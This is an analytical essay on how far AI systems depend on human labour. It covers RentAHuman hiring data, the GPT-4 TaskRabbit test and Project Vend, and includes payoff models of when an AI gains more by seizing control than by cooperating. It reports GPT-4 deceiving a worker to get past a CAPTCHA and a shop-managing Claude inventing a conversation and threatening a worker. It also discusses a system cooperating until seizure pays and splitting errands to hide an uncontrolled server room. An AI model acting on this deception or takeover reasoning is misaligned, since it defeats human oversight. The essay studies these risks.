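If people have to do even a small part of the work, that part limits how much faster the whole can go. Let h be the share of the work that only people can do, and let s be the speed-up of the rest. A job that used to take one day now takes h days for the human part and (1 − h)/s days for everything else, so

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With h at 10%, the limit is tenfold however fast the machines become.

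| Share only people can do | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The formula assumes that people work at the same speed as before, but they would work faster in the stage of AI-directed labour. If better instructions doubled their speed, the limit for h = 10% would rise from 10 to 20.

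Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue that bottlenecks matter less than they seem to. If people must handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before workers run out. He expects the last task to be automated by then.

His argument works only if those workers can do the remaining task and live where it is done. If the task is adjusting chip-making machines in Taiwan, a former lorry driver in Ohio can't simply take it up. In the worst case, only the current experts could do the task. They are already busy, so output could not grow until they trained others or someone found a way around the task.

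Optimists can reply that h isn't fixed, because engineers can redesign tasks that are hard for robots. Binder suggests mounting a drill on the arm of a robot that struggles to hold one. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. A data centre can avoid repairing failed servers by leaving them in place and switching to spares, until the spares run out. Halving h from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum speed-up, but while the machines are only ten times faster, the actual speed-up rises only from 5.3 to 6.9.

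Redesign probably gets harder as h falls, because the remaining tasks are the ones that earlier attempts failed on. Lee says that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Needing few people is also different from needing none. An industry with h at 1% could grow a hundredfold, but if the people left, it would stop as soon as it reached the work that only they could do. Very fast growth could therefore come well before self-sufficiency.

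### When could the dependence end?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. Both forecasts are personal judgements rather than the output of a model.

Much of the gap comes from disagreement about whether robots are limited by their AI or their hardware. Cotra suspects it is mainly the AI. Binder agrees, and points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines under competent control can already do skilled work. If they are right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

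Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which lack a human's sense of touch. He considers durability even more important. A robot is a poor replacement for a worker if a motor in its elbow wears out every week, and a machine population would have to do its own repairs. Suppose a robot works 140 hours between breakdowns. If fixing it takes another robot 14 hours, about a tenth of the robots' work goes on repairs. If fixing it and making the spare parts takes more than 140 hours, the number of robots shrinks.

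Lee expects the move from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. This is plausible, since 50,000 capable robots that doubled in number every year would take ten years to reach about 50 million. Binder expects a faster transition because he thinks existing industry will switch to making robots, which it might do if robots were profitable enough.

Lee's caution comes partly from watching one such product, the small delivery robots made by the company Starship. About six years before the conversation, he saw them working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Cotra would reply that delivering lunches isn't very profitable, whereas AI companies already want more chips than the plants can make and would pay a great deal to automate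 any step that limits production.

Cotra also says that very capable AI systems might do without robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. No such machine exists, so neither of them has much evidence to go on.

Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots became much more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. The number of humanoids is already rising fast, though few do useful work yet. Cotra would look at whether machines of any kind were taking over more of the work in chip plants and power stations. Lee pays more attention to humanoids because he thinks specialised machines could take over 95% to 99% of that work and people would still be needed for an essential part of it.

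Cotra also asks about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people keep an AI population going by wearing cameras and earpieces and doing what the AI tells them. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse.

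## How have AI systems got people to do physical work?

AI systems have mostly got people to work by hiring them for small jobs through websites, using an account and money that a human supplied. People have also worked in experimental shops that an AI manages. None of this comes close to Cotra's scenario of a thousand unskilled people keeping an AI population running.

To get a job done, a system has to find someone, explain the work, pay for it and check the result. Systems have found people easily, but they have had more trouble explaining skilled work and checking work they can't see. Some workers have also had trouble getting paid.

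### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case dates from 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Before the release, testers had the model hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, who then helped it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Cox, in *GPT-4 hired unwitting TaskRabbit worker*, reported the story from OpenAI's description, which starts with the model messaging the worker. The testers' own account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, starts earlier and gives humans a much larger part. (ARC Evals later became METR.)

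The testers wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond GPT-4's reach, so they helped when it got stuck on something they considered trivial. They prompted it to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, which solves CAPTCHAs for a fee.

| Step | What the testers did | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Told it to hire someone and supplied a TaskRabbit account | Chose a worker from the site's list |
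| Explain | Typed and clicked for it, and replaced one step of its reasoning | Wrote the job description and the messages |
| Pay | Supplied a debit card with a $250 balance | Offered $20 and later added a 10% tip |
| Check | Ended the test after a puzzle expired | Tried to log in to the new account |

The worker opened the account within minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it got another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with the thought that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help, sent a screenshot and entered the answer, but the site showed a second puzzle. The worker then asked, with a laugh, whether GPT-4 was a robot.

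No tester suggested the lie. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The testers had, however, given it the false name Mary Brown to use, so it was already posing as a person. The lie worked, and the worker solved the second puzzle. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a tip before going back to the login page, but the puzzle there had expired, so its task was still unfinished.

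None of this was physical work. TaskRabbit also offers furniture assembly and minor repairs, and GPT-4 could presumably have hired someone to put up shelves in much the same way. Checking the result would have been harder, because a program can test a login itself but would have to rely on the worker's word or a photograph to know whether the shelves were straight.

### A marketplace for AI agents

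In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search these profiles through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, or through an ordinary programming interface. It can then book someone or post a job for people to apply for. The site holds the payment in escrow until the job is complete.

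The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably just a gimmick. One early posting offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Other postings were for more ordinary tasks, such as collecting a registered package from a post office.

Workers joined RentAHuman much faster than employers did. In its first days, the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand people per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. By July 2026 it claimed 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* gives a figure of over 787,000 profiles.

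Many of these people may never have intended to work. JURIST's commentator, for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity. The number of applications is better evidence that willing workers are easy to find. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 postings visible on 20 February. The median posting had 29 applications, and one had 7,815.

Labour on the site was cheap. Excluding two joke postings priced at around $1 million, the median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings offered less than $10. The 303 postings offered 12,049 places in total, because one posting can cover many workers. For instance, an employer who wanted 500 people to follow a social media account could post one job with 500 places at $1 each.

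Employers appear to have filled 295 of the 12,049 places in the 303 postings that Mehta and Deshkumar describe, or about 2.4%. They write that 295 of the postings were filled or partly filled, but this can't be right, because they also list 168 postings as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 must be places, since 194 of them came from nine postings. The 2.4% is uncertain too, because one of their tables gives a fill rate of 0.8%, and the same table gives about 30,000 applications where their text gives about 51,000.

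Both rates make getting one ordinary job done look harder than it was, because postings with hundreds of places weigh heavily in the total. About one posting in six (50 of 303) had at least one place filled. Employers had assigned a worker in 39 postings and partly filled another 9, and 2 of the 37 postings marked as completed recorded a filled place.

### How many of the employers were AI systems?

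Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 postings to programmatic channels, 47 through MCP and 52 through the programming interface. The rest came through the ordinary website. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set from 31 May and relied on the site's labels for who had posted each job. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported on that study in the Spanish newspaper El País.

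| | Mehta and Deshkumar | YeckehZaare |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
| Postings | 303 | 779 |
| Labelled human | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |
| Labelled agent or bot | 0 | 72 (9%) |
| Posted through programmatic channels | 99 (33%) | Not counted |
| Need for a body | 8% did not allow remote work | 49% asked for physical action |

About 9% of the jobs posted in May carried a label saying an AI agent had posted them. But in February all 99 programmatic postings carried the label "human", so the label didn't separate people from software that month. Users or the site assign the labels, and the public data offers no way to verify them.

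The May figures may have the same problem. One display name appeared on half of the 72 postings labelled agent or bot, and also on 13 labelled human. Two employers may have used the same name, or one employer's postings may have carried different labels.

The channel used to post a job is also limited evidence of whether a person or software posted it. A person can post through the programming interface, and software can operate a browser and look like a person. One MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, too fast for someone filling in a form each time. That is good evidence that software submitted them, but a person might have written all 20 and told the software to post them.

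The two studies therefore can't show whether agents were doing more or less of the hiring by May. The share of postings that came from software had fallen to 24% after the launch week. If it had stayed there, about 190 of the May postings would have come from software, far more than the 72 with an agent label. Nobody measured that share in May, so the estimate only illustrates how many postings the labels might have missed.

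The February figure of 8% and the May figure of 49% also measure different things, so they don't show that physical work became a larger share of postings. The February figure comes from a setting that marks whether a job allows remote work, while in May human coders read each posting and decided whether it asked for physical action. A job to photograph any shop window could count as remote, because the worker can live anywhere, but still require physical action.

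In May, physical action appeared in 75% of postings labelled agent or bot and 45% of those labelled human. This fits the idea that software hires people mainly to do what it can't. But the 72 postings came from only 20 display names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork. YeckehZaare noticed the pattern only after looking at the data and treats it as a hypothesis to test on new postings.

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. This admission is more credible than the sign-up figures because it goes against his interest in presenting the site as a place where machines hire people.

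A hire is evidence of propensity only if nobody asked the agent to make it. Mehta and Deshkumar found a few possible examples. An MCP account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a programming tool, and the user may not have known. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." The researchers can't rule out that a person was behind postings like these, so neither study contains a confirmed case of an AI hiring someone unasked.

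### Getting paid and proving the work

Workers have to trust the employer, because some jobs let the employer get what it wants before it owes anything. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, one of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application, so the employer owed nothing. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

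Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that employers do this systematically, because 35 of the 37 postings marked completed had no filled places. But employers might instead have given up on those postings and closed them, or the site might not have updated its count. The researchers tried only one job, too few to estimate how often workers go unpaid.

Some workers do get paid. According to Pérez Colomé, a human artist, Peter Weiler, paid someone $70 in October 2026 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. Weiler wanted to test the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The posting gave no reason for the job. People will evidently do simple, harmless tasks without knowing what they are for.

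Revenue is poor evidence of how many such jobs get done. On *RentAHuman*, a page by the start-up investor Y Combinator, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, which customers pay for whether or not they hire anyone.

The employer, meanwhile, doesn't know whether the worker did the job. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that the site releases payment for physical tasks only when the AI agent is fully satisfied, which requires suitable proof such as photos. Employers asked for photos in 37% of the May postings, video in 27% and proof of location in 11%. Photos are weak evidence for an agent that can't visit the place, since a worker could send an old or AI-generated picture.

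An agent can ask for stronger proof, but that makes the job less attractive. YeckehZaare found that 31% of the postings required workers to prove their identity, 24% required them to use one of their own accounts, and some required repeated checks. The advertised price doesn't include the privacy workers give up.

Hiring several people for the same job is another way to guard against failure. If each worker has an independent 60% chance of doing a $25 job properly, an agent that spends $75 to hire three has a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. But if their reports disagree, the agent has to work out which to believe. Hiring several people works better for a question with a definite answer, such as a shop's opening hours, because honest workers will give the same answer and careless ones may not. It is less useful for a repair, since three people can't each fix the same pump, and a bad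 first attempt may make it worse.

Instructions can also be wrong in ways no person has noticed. One automated system on RentAHuman, GroundAssist, hired people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address. Some of the addresses were local ones, which always refer to the computer that opens them, so a worker who used one would have sent the answer to their own machine. Mehta and Deshkumar cite these addresses as a sign that software wrote the postings, and the addresses also suggest that nobody checked whether the results could arrive.

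### AI managers with human staff

In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, a version of Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and could send messages asking for physical help. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves in response, so the model didn't have to recruit a stranger for every task. The shop and its customers were real, unlike the simulated vending machines that Andon Labs uses to compare models.

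The model lost money and made mistakes about who could do its physical work. It invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find someone else to do the restocking. It later said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The shop kept running because the people around the model ignored these mistakes and acted sensibly.

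Andon Labs has since opened other shops in which an AI manages human staff. Working in them is closer to ordinary employment than working through RentAHuman, because the same people come back and can learn what the manager wants. But a company backs the AI and can sign the lease, take legal responsibility for wages and step in when something goes wrong. Workers may accept strange instructions more readily because they know this. The shops can therefore show whether an AI can direct people who have agreed to work for it, but not whether it could assemble a workforce without a human organisation's backing.

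Restocking a shelf also takes no special training, and a worker with common sense can usually fill in whatever the manager leaves vague. Many of the tasks that keep a data centre or chip plant running take more than common sense, so the manager would need either skilled workers or a way to make unskilled ones good enough.

### Can instructions replace skill?

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed a core sequence of practical tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

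These percentages fit 4 out of 77 people with AI help and 5 out of 76 without, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI help made people worse. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI help lowering the completion rate by as much as 9 percentage points or raising it by as much as 6, which would nearly double it. The trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but not one large enough to turn most novices into competent technicians.

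The obvious explanation is that practical skill is hard to put into words. An experienced technician notices that a liquid looks slightly wrong or that a grip is too tight, but a beginner may not know there is anything to report. The AI then gives advice that fits the beginner's description but not what is happening on the bench. The same difficulty arises in a chip plant, where Lee thinks much of the essential knowledge has never been written down.

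The trial doesn't settle how Cotra's thousand people would do, because an AI could watch their hands through the cameras and interrupt before a mistake spoiled the work. Models have also improved since mid-2025. And an AI employer with money doesn't need to teach beginners if it can hire skilled people, as RentAHuman's employers try to do when they advertise for photographers and software testers. The result counts most against plans that assume anyone with hands can do anything an AI can explain.

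Splitting a job into simpler tasks might reduce the skill each worker needs. One worker could read a gauge and another could turn a valve without either understanding the machine. Many factories already work this way. But somebody has to design the tasks and notice when they don't fit together, and each handover adds another result for the AI to check remotely.

### Help without pay

An AI system with no money could try persuasion instead. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraising canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The AI also out-persuaded champion debaters. The donation result is more useful here because people had to act, by giving their own money, and not just report a change of opinion.

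Still, donating is much easier than doing a day's work. Someone can donate in a few seconds from anywhere, while a repair may take hours of travel and effort and needs a person with the right skill. An AI that is good at raising money may do better to pay an electrician than to persuade one to work for free. To do this, it would need control of the money, which an AI collecting donations for a charity doesn't have.

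The experiment also concerned giving, which most people already approve of in principle. Persuading someone to do something they have a professional duty to question may be much harder. In August 2026, AISI reported that a software project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused a request made under false identities. The request needed the maintainer's permission, and money may not buy that kind of help.

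One refusal doesn't show how often such requests fail, but it does show that a false identity isn't always enough, even online, where false identities are easy to create. GPT-4 had an easier task in lying to the TaskRabbit worker, who was already being paid, had nothing to lose by solving one more puzzle and had no duty to find out who was asking. A maintainer who accepts a harmful change may hurt everyone who uses the project, so maintainers have good reason to examine the change itself and give less weight to how plausible the sender sounds.

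### Identity checks

GPT-4 hired the TaskRabbit worker to get past a check meant to keep programs out. Some postings on RentAHuman had a similar purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight that asked people to create accounts for someone else. One paid $12 to $15 per account for up to 100 accounts. Another offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform and attracted 35 applications. Five more paid small sums in cryptocurrency to people who would register on exchanges and complete the identity checks.

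These postings may all have come from human fraudsters, who have bought accounts this way for years, but they show what an AI system could buy. A bank can stop software from opening an account by itself if it asks for a face and a passport, but it has more trouble when the software pays a real person to open the account and hand over the password.

In nearly a third of the May postings on RentAHuman, the employer asked for proof of the worker's identity, but workers had no reliable way to learn whether an employer was a person. In February, one MCP account had used three different names. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the site label postings by the channel they came through and have a human approve risky ones before they appear.

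The researchers also tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 postings, only one of them harmless. The rules would probably do worse on new postings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these same 303. The count of abusive postings is also uncertain, because the rules supposedly caught 51, but the six kinds of abuse the researchers describe add up to only 35.

Some of the postings labelled security-relevant look harmless. Both researchers gave that label to a posting by an agent called "Clawdia" because it asked for an item to reach a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what is clearly the same posting. The item was a cold Pepsi, and the person waiting for it was the agent's user. The posting shows that an agent can specify a physical errand precisely enough for a stranger to carry it out, but it doesn't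 establish that anyone did.

### Who pays, and who is to blame

Somebody has to pay when an AI agent hires a person. Krook points out that an agent can use a site such as Fiverr or Upwork once its user gives it login details and a credit card. The card can be traced to a person or company, and the issuer can limit spending or block the account. RentAHuman's early payments went through cryptocurrency wallets without those safeguards, although heise online reports that the site also works with Stripe, an ordinary payment company. Payment records are therefore likely to identify the user in some cases but not others.

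Blame is harder to assign when the worker doesn't know what the job is for. For example, a user might ask an agent to find out why a competitor is doing so well. The agent could pay one person to photograph the competitor's loading bay, another to phone and ask when the manager is away, and a third to collect a box that turns out to contain stolen documents. Each person sees a small errand, and the user never asked for a theft.

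Under English law, someone who assists or encourages an offence can be tried as if they had committed it, provided they intended to help. If the person who carries it out doesn't know about the crime, the law can treat them as an *innocent agent* and hold the organiser responsible. Krook argues that these rules fail when the organiser is an AI, because the law doesn't recognise software as a person or attribute a guilty mind to it. The worker lacks the intent, the user didn't want the crime, and the developer may not have been able to foresee it.

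Philosophers and lawyers call this a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody is answerable. If the user told the agent to steal the documents, a court can treat the user as the organiser and the agent as a tool, so someone is answerable. The gap arises when the user had a lawful aim but the agent chose criminal means, which is the case instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. It can also arise in practice when the user is anonymous or when several agents divide the work, so that nobody can trace who decided what.

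A British case shows how a court might approach the question, though it involved no hiring. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail planned to kill the Queen and discussed the plan with a chatbot, which replied approvingly. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. The court sentenced Chail but did not decide whether the chatbot or its maker was also at fault. According to Krook, a human who had said the same things might well have faced charges, since even a few words of encouragement can be enough.

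Krook proposes to close the gap by holding users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that they intended any harm. He would also create offences for knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards and make developers liable for serious harm to the public. He considers punishing the AI itself impractical.

The case for strict liability is stronger for users than for workers. A user can cap what an agent spends, require approval before it hires anyone, and read what it posts. Making users liable for their agents' crimes would give them a reason to take these precautions. A worker usually sees only one errand, and on RentAHuman in February the site would almost certainly have labelled the employer human even if it was an AI agent. Some jobs are suspicious enough that workers should refuse them, such as one that offered $60 an hour to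 impersonate somebody in job interviews. But a $25 job photographing a loading bay may be innocent, and the worker has no practical way to find out.

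## Does needing people restrain such a system?

A system that needs electricians to repair its power supply has a reason not to harm them, because no AI system in 2026 could go without those repairs for long. Workers can also refuse to work, and Lee hopes the tens of millions of people serving an AI population would do so. People would have this leverage even if training had failed to give the system good values.

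Being needed protects people only as long as they offer something the system can't get more easily another way. It also protects some people much more directly than others. A system that relied on chip technicians in Taiwan would have no similar reason to spare a novelist in Lisbon. But the technicians need food, doctors and schools, and they might stop work if the system harmed people they cared about, so the system's need for a few million specialists could indirectly protect many others.

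### Why a better worker still hires a worse one

The theory of *comparative advantage*, which economists use to explain international trade, implies that people might keep this leverage even if machines could do every job better. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate it with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take a full hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The accountant has the comparative advantage because she gives up less by doing the job.

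In the AI version of the lawyer example, a system's goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, and it is better than people at everything, including looking after its own servers. Steering repair robots would use computing power that could go to finding primes. The system may therefore do better to offer people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for work on the server racks. The lawyer is short of time, but an AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or electricity.

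Whether a system gains by hiring people depends largely on whether it is short of AI chips or energy. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system that is short of chips can gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, for uses such as food and heating. If the system is short of energy and can do the repairs with less of it than people would use, hiring them wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people starve. They add that a very capable system might build fusion reactors and become short of chips instead. That might restore its reason to hire people, but only if they survived until the reactors worked.

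### Why people don't trade with ants

Some people reply that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because the strong don't trade with the very weak, just as we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues that this comparison is wrong about ants. They could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or finding leaks inside walls. We can't take this work by force, because killing the ants wouldn't get it done.

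Grace supposes that a million ants would work for $5 a day, since they eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She estimates that they could move about 70 grams a day, based on how long a colony of meat ants takes to strip a carcass. She thinks this is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, where human cleaners cost around $35 an hour.

On her account, trade fails because we can't communicate with ants. Nobody can tell them what the job is or that they'll get something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can communicate with people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. Even a very simple bargain can be useful. If ants understood that leaving the house would save them from poison, both sides would gain.

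Grace's argument about ants is convincing, but it is only partly reassuring for people. She concedes that ants can do many things we can't, while people may eventually have no such skills to offer an AI system. Communication also makes coercion possible, because an AI system that can offer people a wage can also threaten them. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and valued their work highly, but they took it by force.

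### A gain from trade may not be a living

The theory of comparative advantage implies that both sides do at least as well by trading as they would on their own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* focuses on this comparison. A country that gets a bad price for its wine can keep the wine and make its own cloth. A worker who gets a bad offer may have no land to farm and no savings, and could go hungry without the trade. If the stronger side can take the land, the weaker side doesn't have the option of being left alone.

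The theory also doesn't determine who gets most of the gain, as an article on the economics website Econlib points out. What a system would pay has an upper limit, because above a certain price it would do better to use its own machines:

highest wage = machine time the job would take × value of that time elsewhere

Suppose a person can do a repair in an hour, a robot needs two hours of a chip's time to do it, and a person needs $8 an hour to live. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the robot itself.

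| Value of an hour of chip time | Most the system would pay | Can a worker live on it? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $40 | Yes |
| $5 | $10 | Just |
| $1 | $2 | No |

In the last row, someone with another income could still gain by doing the repair for $2, so the theory holds, but nobody could live on that wage. The limit could rise or fall as AI improves. Smarter systems would raise it by getting more out of each hour of chip time, which is why Salib and Goldstein think people who maintain servers could become very rich. Cheaper chips and quicker robots would lower it. If a fully automated industry could double its output every year, as Binder calculates, chip time might quickly become cheap.

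### When seizure pays more than cooperation

So far the system has only chosen between hiring people and using its own machines. It might also consider seizing everything. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. When people and machines work together, they produce 100. People keep 20 of this, so the system gets 80. If the system seizes control, it gets only what its machines can produce alone, and if the attempt fails it gets nothing. Let M be what the machines can produce alone and r the risk of failure. Seizure then pays more when

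(1 − r) × M > 80

| Output of machines alone | Risk of failure | Expected value of seizure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 27 | Cooperate |
| 95 | 30% | 66.5 | Cooperate |
| 95 | 10% | 85.5 | Seize |

In this example, seizure yields more than restraint only when the system depends little on people and the risk of failure is low. If the machines can produce no more than 80 without people, seizure never yields more, even if it is certain to succeed. If they can produce 95, it yields more only when the risk of failure is below about 16%. This is a simple case of Carlsmith's comparison between a system's best harmless option and a risky attempt at seizure, and it assumes the system has no dislike of the means.

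The share that people keep also affects the choice. If they kept 40 instead of 20, the system would get only 60 by cooperating, and it would gain more from seizure in the second row as well. In the third row, it would gain more from cooperation if people accepted less than 14.5. As machines improve, people may therefore have to choose between a smaller share and a greater risk of conflict. If the machines could produce the full 100 alone, only the risk that seizure would fail would give the system a reason to leave people a share.

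Dependence on people in general is a much weaker restraint on stealing from particular people than on seizing everything. A system could cheat one supplier or take one company's servers and keep working with everyone else. It would then lose only the victim's cooperation, plus any damage to its reputation if others found out.

### How long the need lasts

The example also treats the choice as a single decision, but a system could cooperate now and seize control later. While its machines produce 30, it does best by cooperating, and it can spend part of its income on better machines. Once they produce 95 and the risk is down to 10%, it seizes control. Until then, it would behave like a system that intended to cooperate for ever, so we couldn't tell from years of good behaviour which kind we had.

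In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence could use people for physical work at first, but only until it had built something better. After that, they argue, people would be using land, energy and materials that it could use for other purposes.

This is a serious weakness in the case for restraint, but the argument holds only if machines take over every essential task, and forecasts of when they could do so differ by decades. People also have some control over the pace, because they would have to build the first robot factories. Workers could refuse to build their own replacements, but each factory would look like ordinary automation, and its owners would have good commercial reasons to build it.

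### Rights that make cooperation pay

The example assumes that the system gets to keep its 80. Under present law, an AI system is property, so it has no right to any of the 80. Its owner can take whatever it earns, forbid it to make deals, and delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict likely once systems are capable enough to have some chance of winning. They think current systems are too weak to have such a chance.

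In their model, people and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the system down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. This situation is called a *prisoner's dilemma*.

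Salib and Goldstein argue that punishing a system for attacking wouldn't help, because the system already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal promise never to shut it down wouldn't help much either, since people could break the promise when keeping it became a burden. They propose instead letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Courts could enforce small contracts, such as one trading some computing power for a new medicine. But a contract between people and AI systems not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

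In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, so trading beats even a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But with discounting, there is a limit to what an endless series of trades can be worth. If the agent multiplies the value of each successive trade by δ, the total is

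3 / (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a system that discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would never find that trading beats a successful attack, however long it continued. A small chance each day that trade will end has the same effect as discounting. Trades worth more than 3 would make the condition easier to meet, and the 3 is as arbitrary as the 5,000.

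The model also works only if trade has no fixed end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. If both sides knew that the system would stop needing people on a certain date, each would gain by attacking on the last day. Each would then want to attack the day before, and so on back to the present. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the system would need people for physical work only temporarily, this reasoning could undo the incentive that the rights are supposed to create, although nobody would know the exact date.

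Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. The rights could also help here by showing the AI system that people intend to trade. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace, and Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. These findings support the general idea, but in both cases neither side could build machines to replace the other.

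Rights would also let a system become rich enough to buy weapons, influence or more computing power, which would make it need people less. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to those rights. A system might have to report how it uses its computing power, and lose money if it improved itself without human oversight. They also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose a conflict. In the third row of the example, destroying 20 of the 95 would lower the value of seizure from 85.5 to 67.5, so the system would cooperate. But such a device could go off by mistake, and a system planning a seizure would try to disable it first. Salib and Goldstein accept that no legal right would restrain a system that could win while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade.

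### When institutions stop needing workers

People could also lose their share without any system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need staff and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work, companies and states would have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

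For example, a government that relies on income tax loses revenue when its citizens are too ill or badly educated to work. A government that taxed data centres instead could neglect schools and hospitals without losing much revenue. It would also have less to fear from a general strike. If machines did the policing, it wouldn't need officers willing to act against a crowd.

However, usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. Governments already support children, pensioners and others who don't work, and people can vote whether or not they have jobs. But most voters in democracies either work or expect to retire on what workers produce, and workers could stop the economy if officials ignored them. No democracy has yet had to keep its promises to a population whose work it didn't need, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument is hard to test in advance. A government that kept up public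 services as its tax income from workers fell would be evidence against it.

### How well can workers refuse?

While a system still needs people, their leverage over it depends on whether they would stop working. To refuse a harmful job, a worker has to recognise that it is harmful. Workers on RentAHuman have done errands without knowing what the errands were for or whether a person had ordered them.

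Dividing the work into small tasks hides its purpose further, as with the errands around a competitor's loading bay. A system that wanted a server room outside its operators' control could hire an electrician, a courier and a student for separate tasks, and none of them would have much reason to refuse. A large data centre would be far harder to hide, since it needs planning permission and enough electricity to make the power company ask questions. Dividing the work could therefore hide a modest theft or a backup copy more easily than the building of an entire industry.

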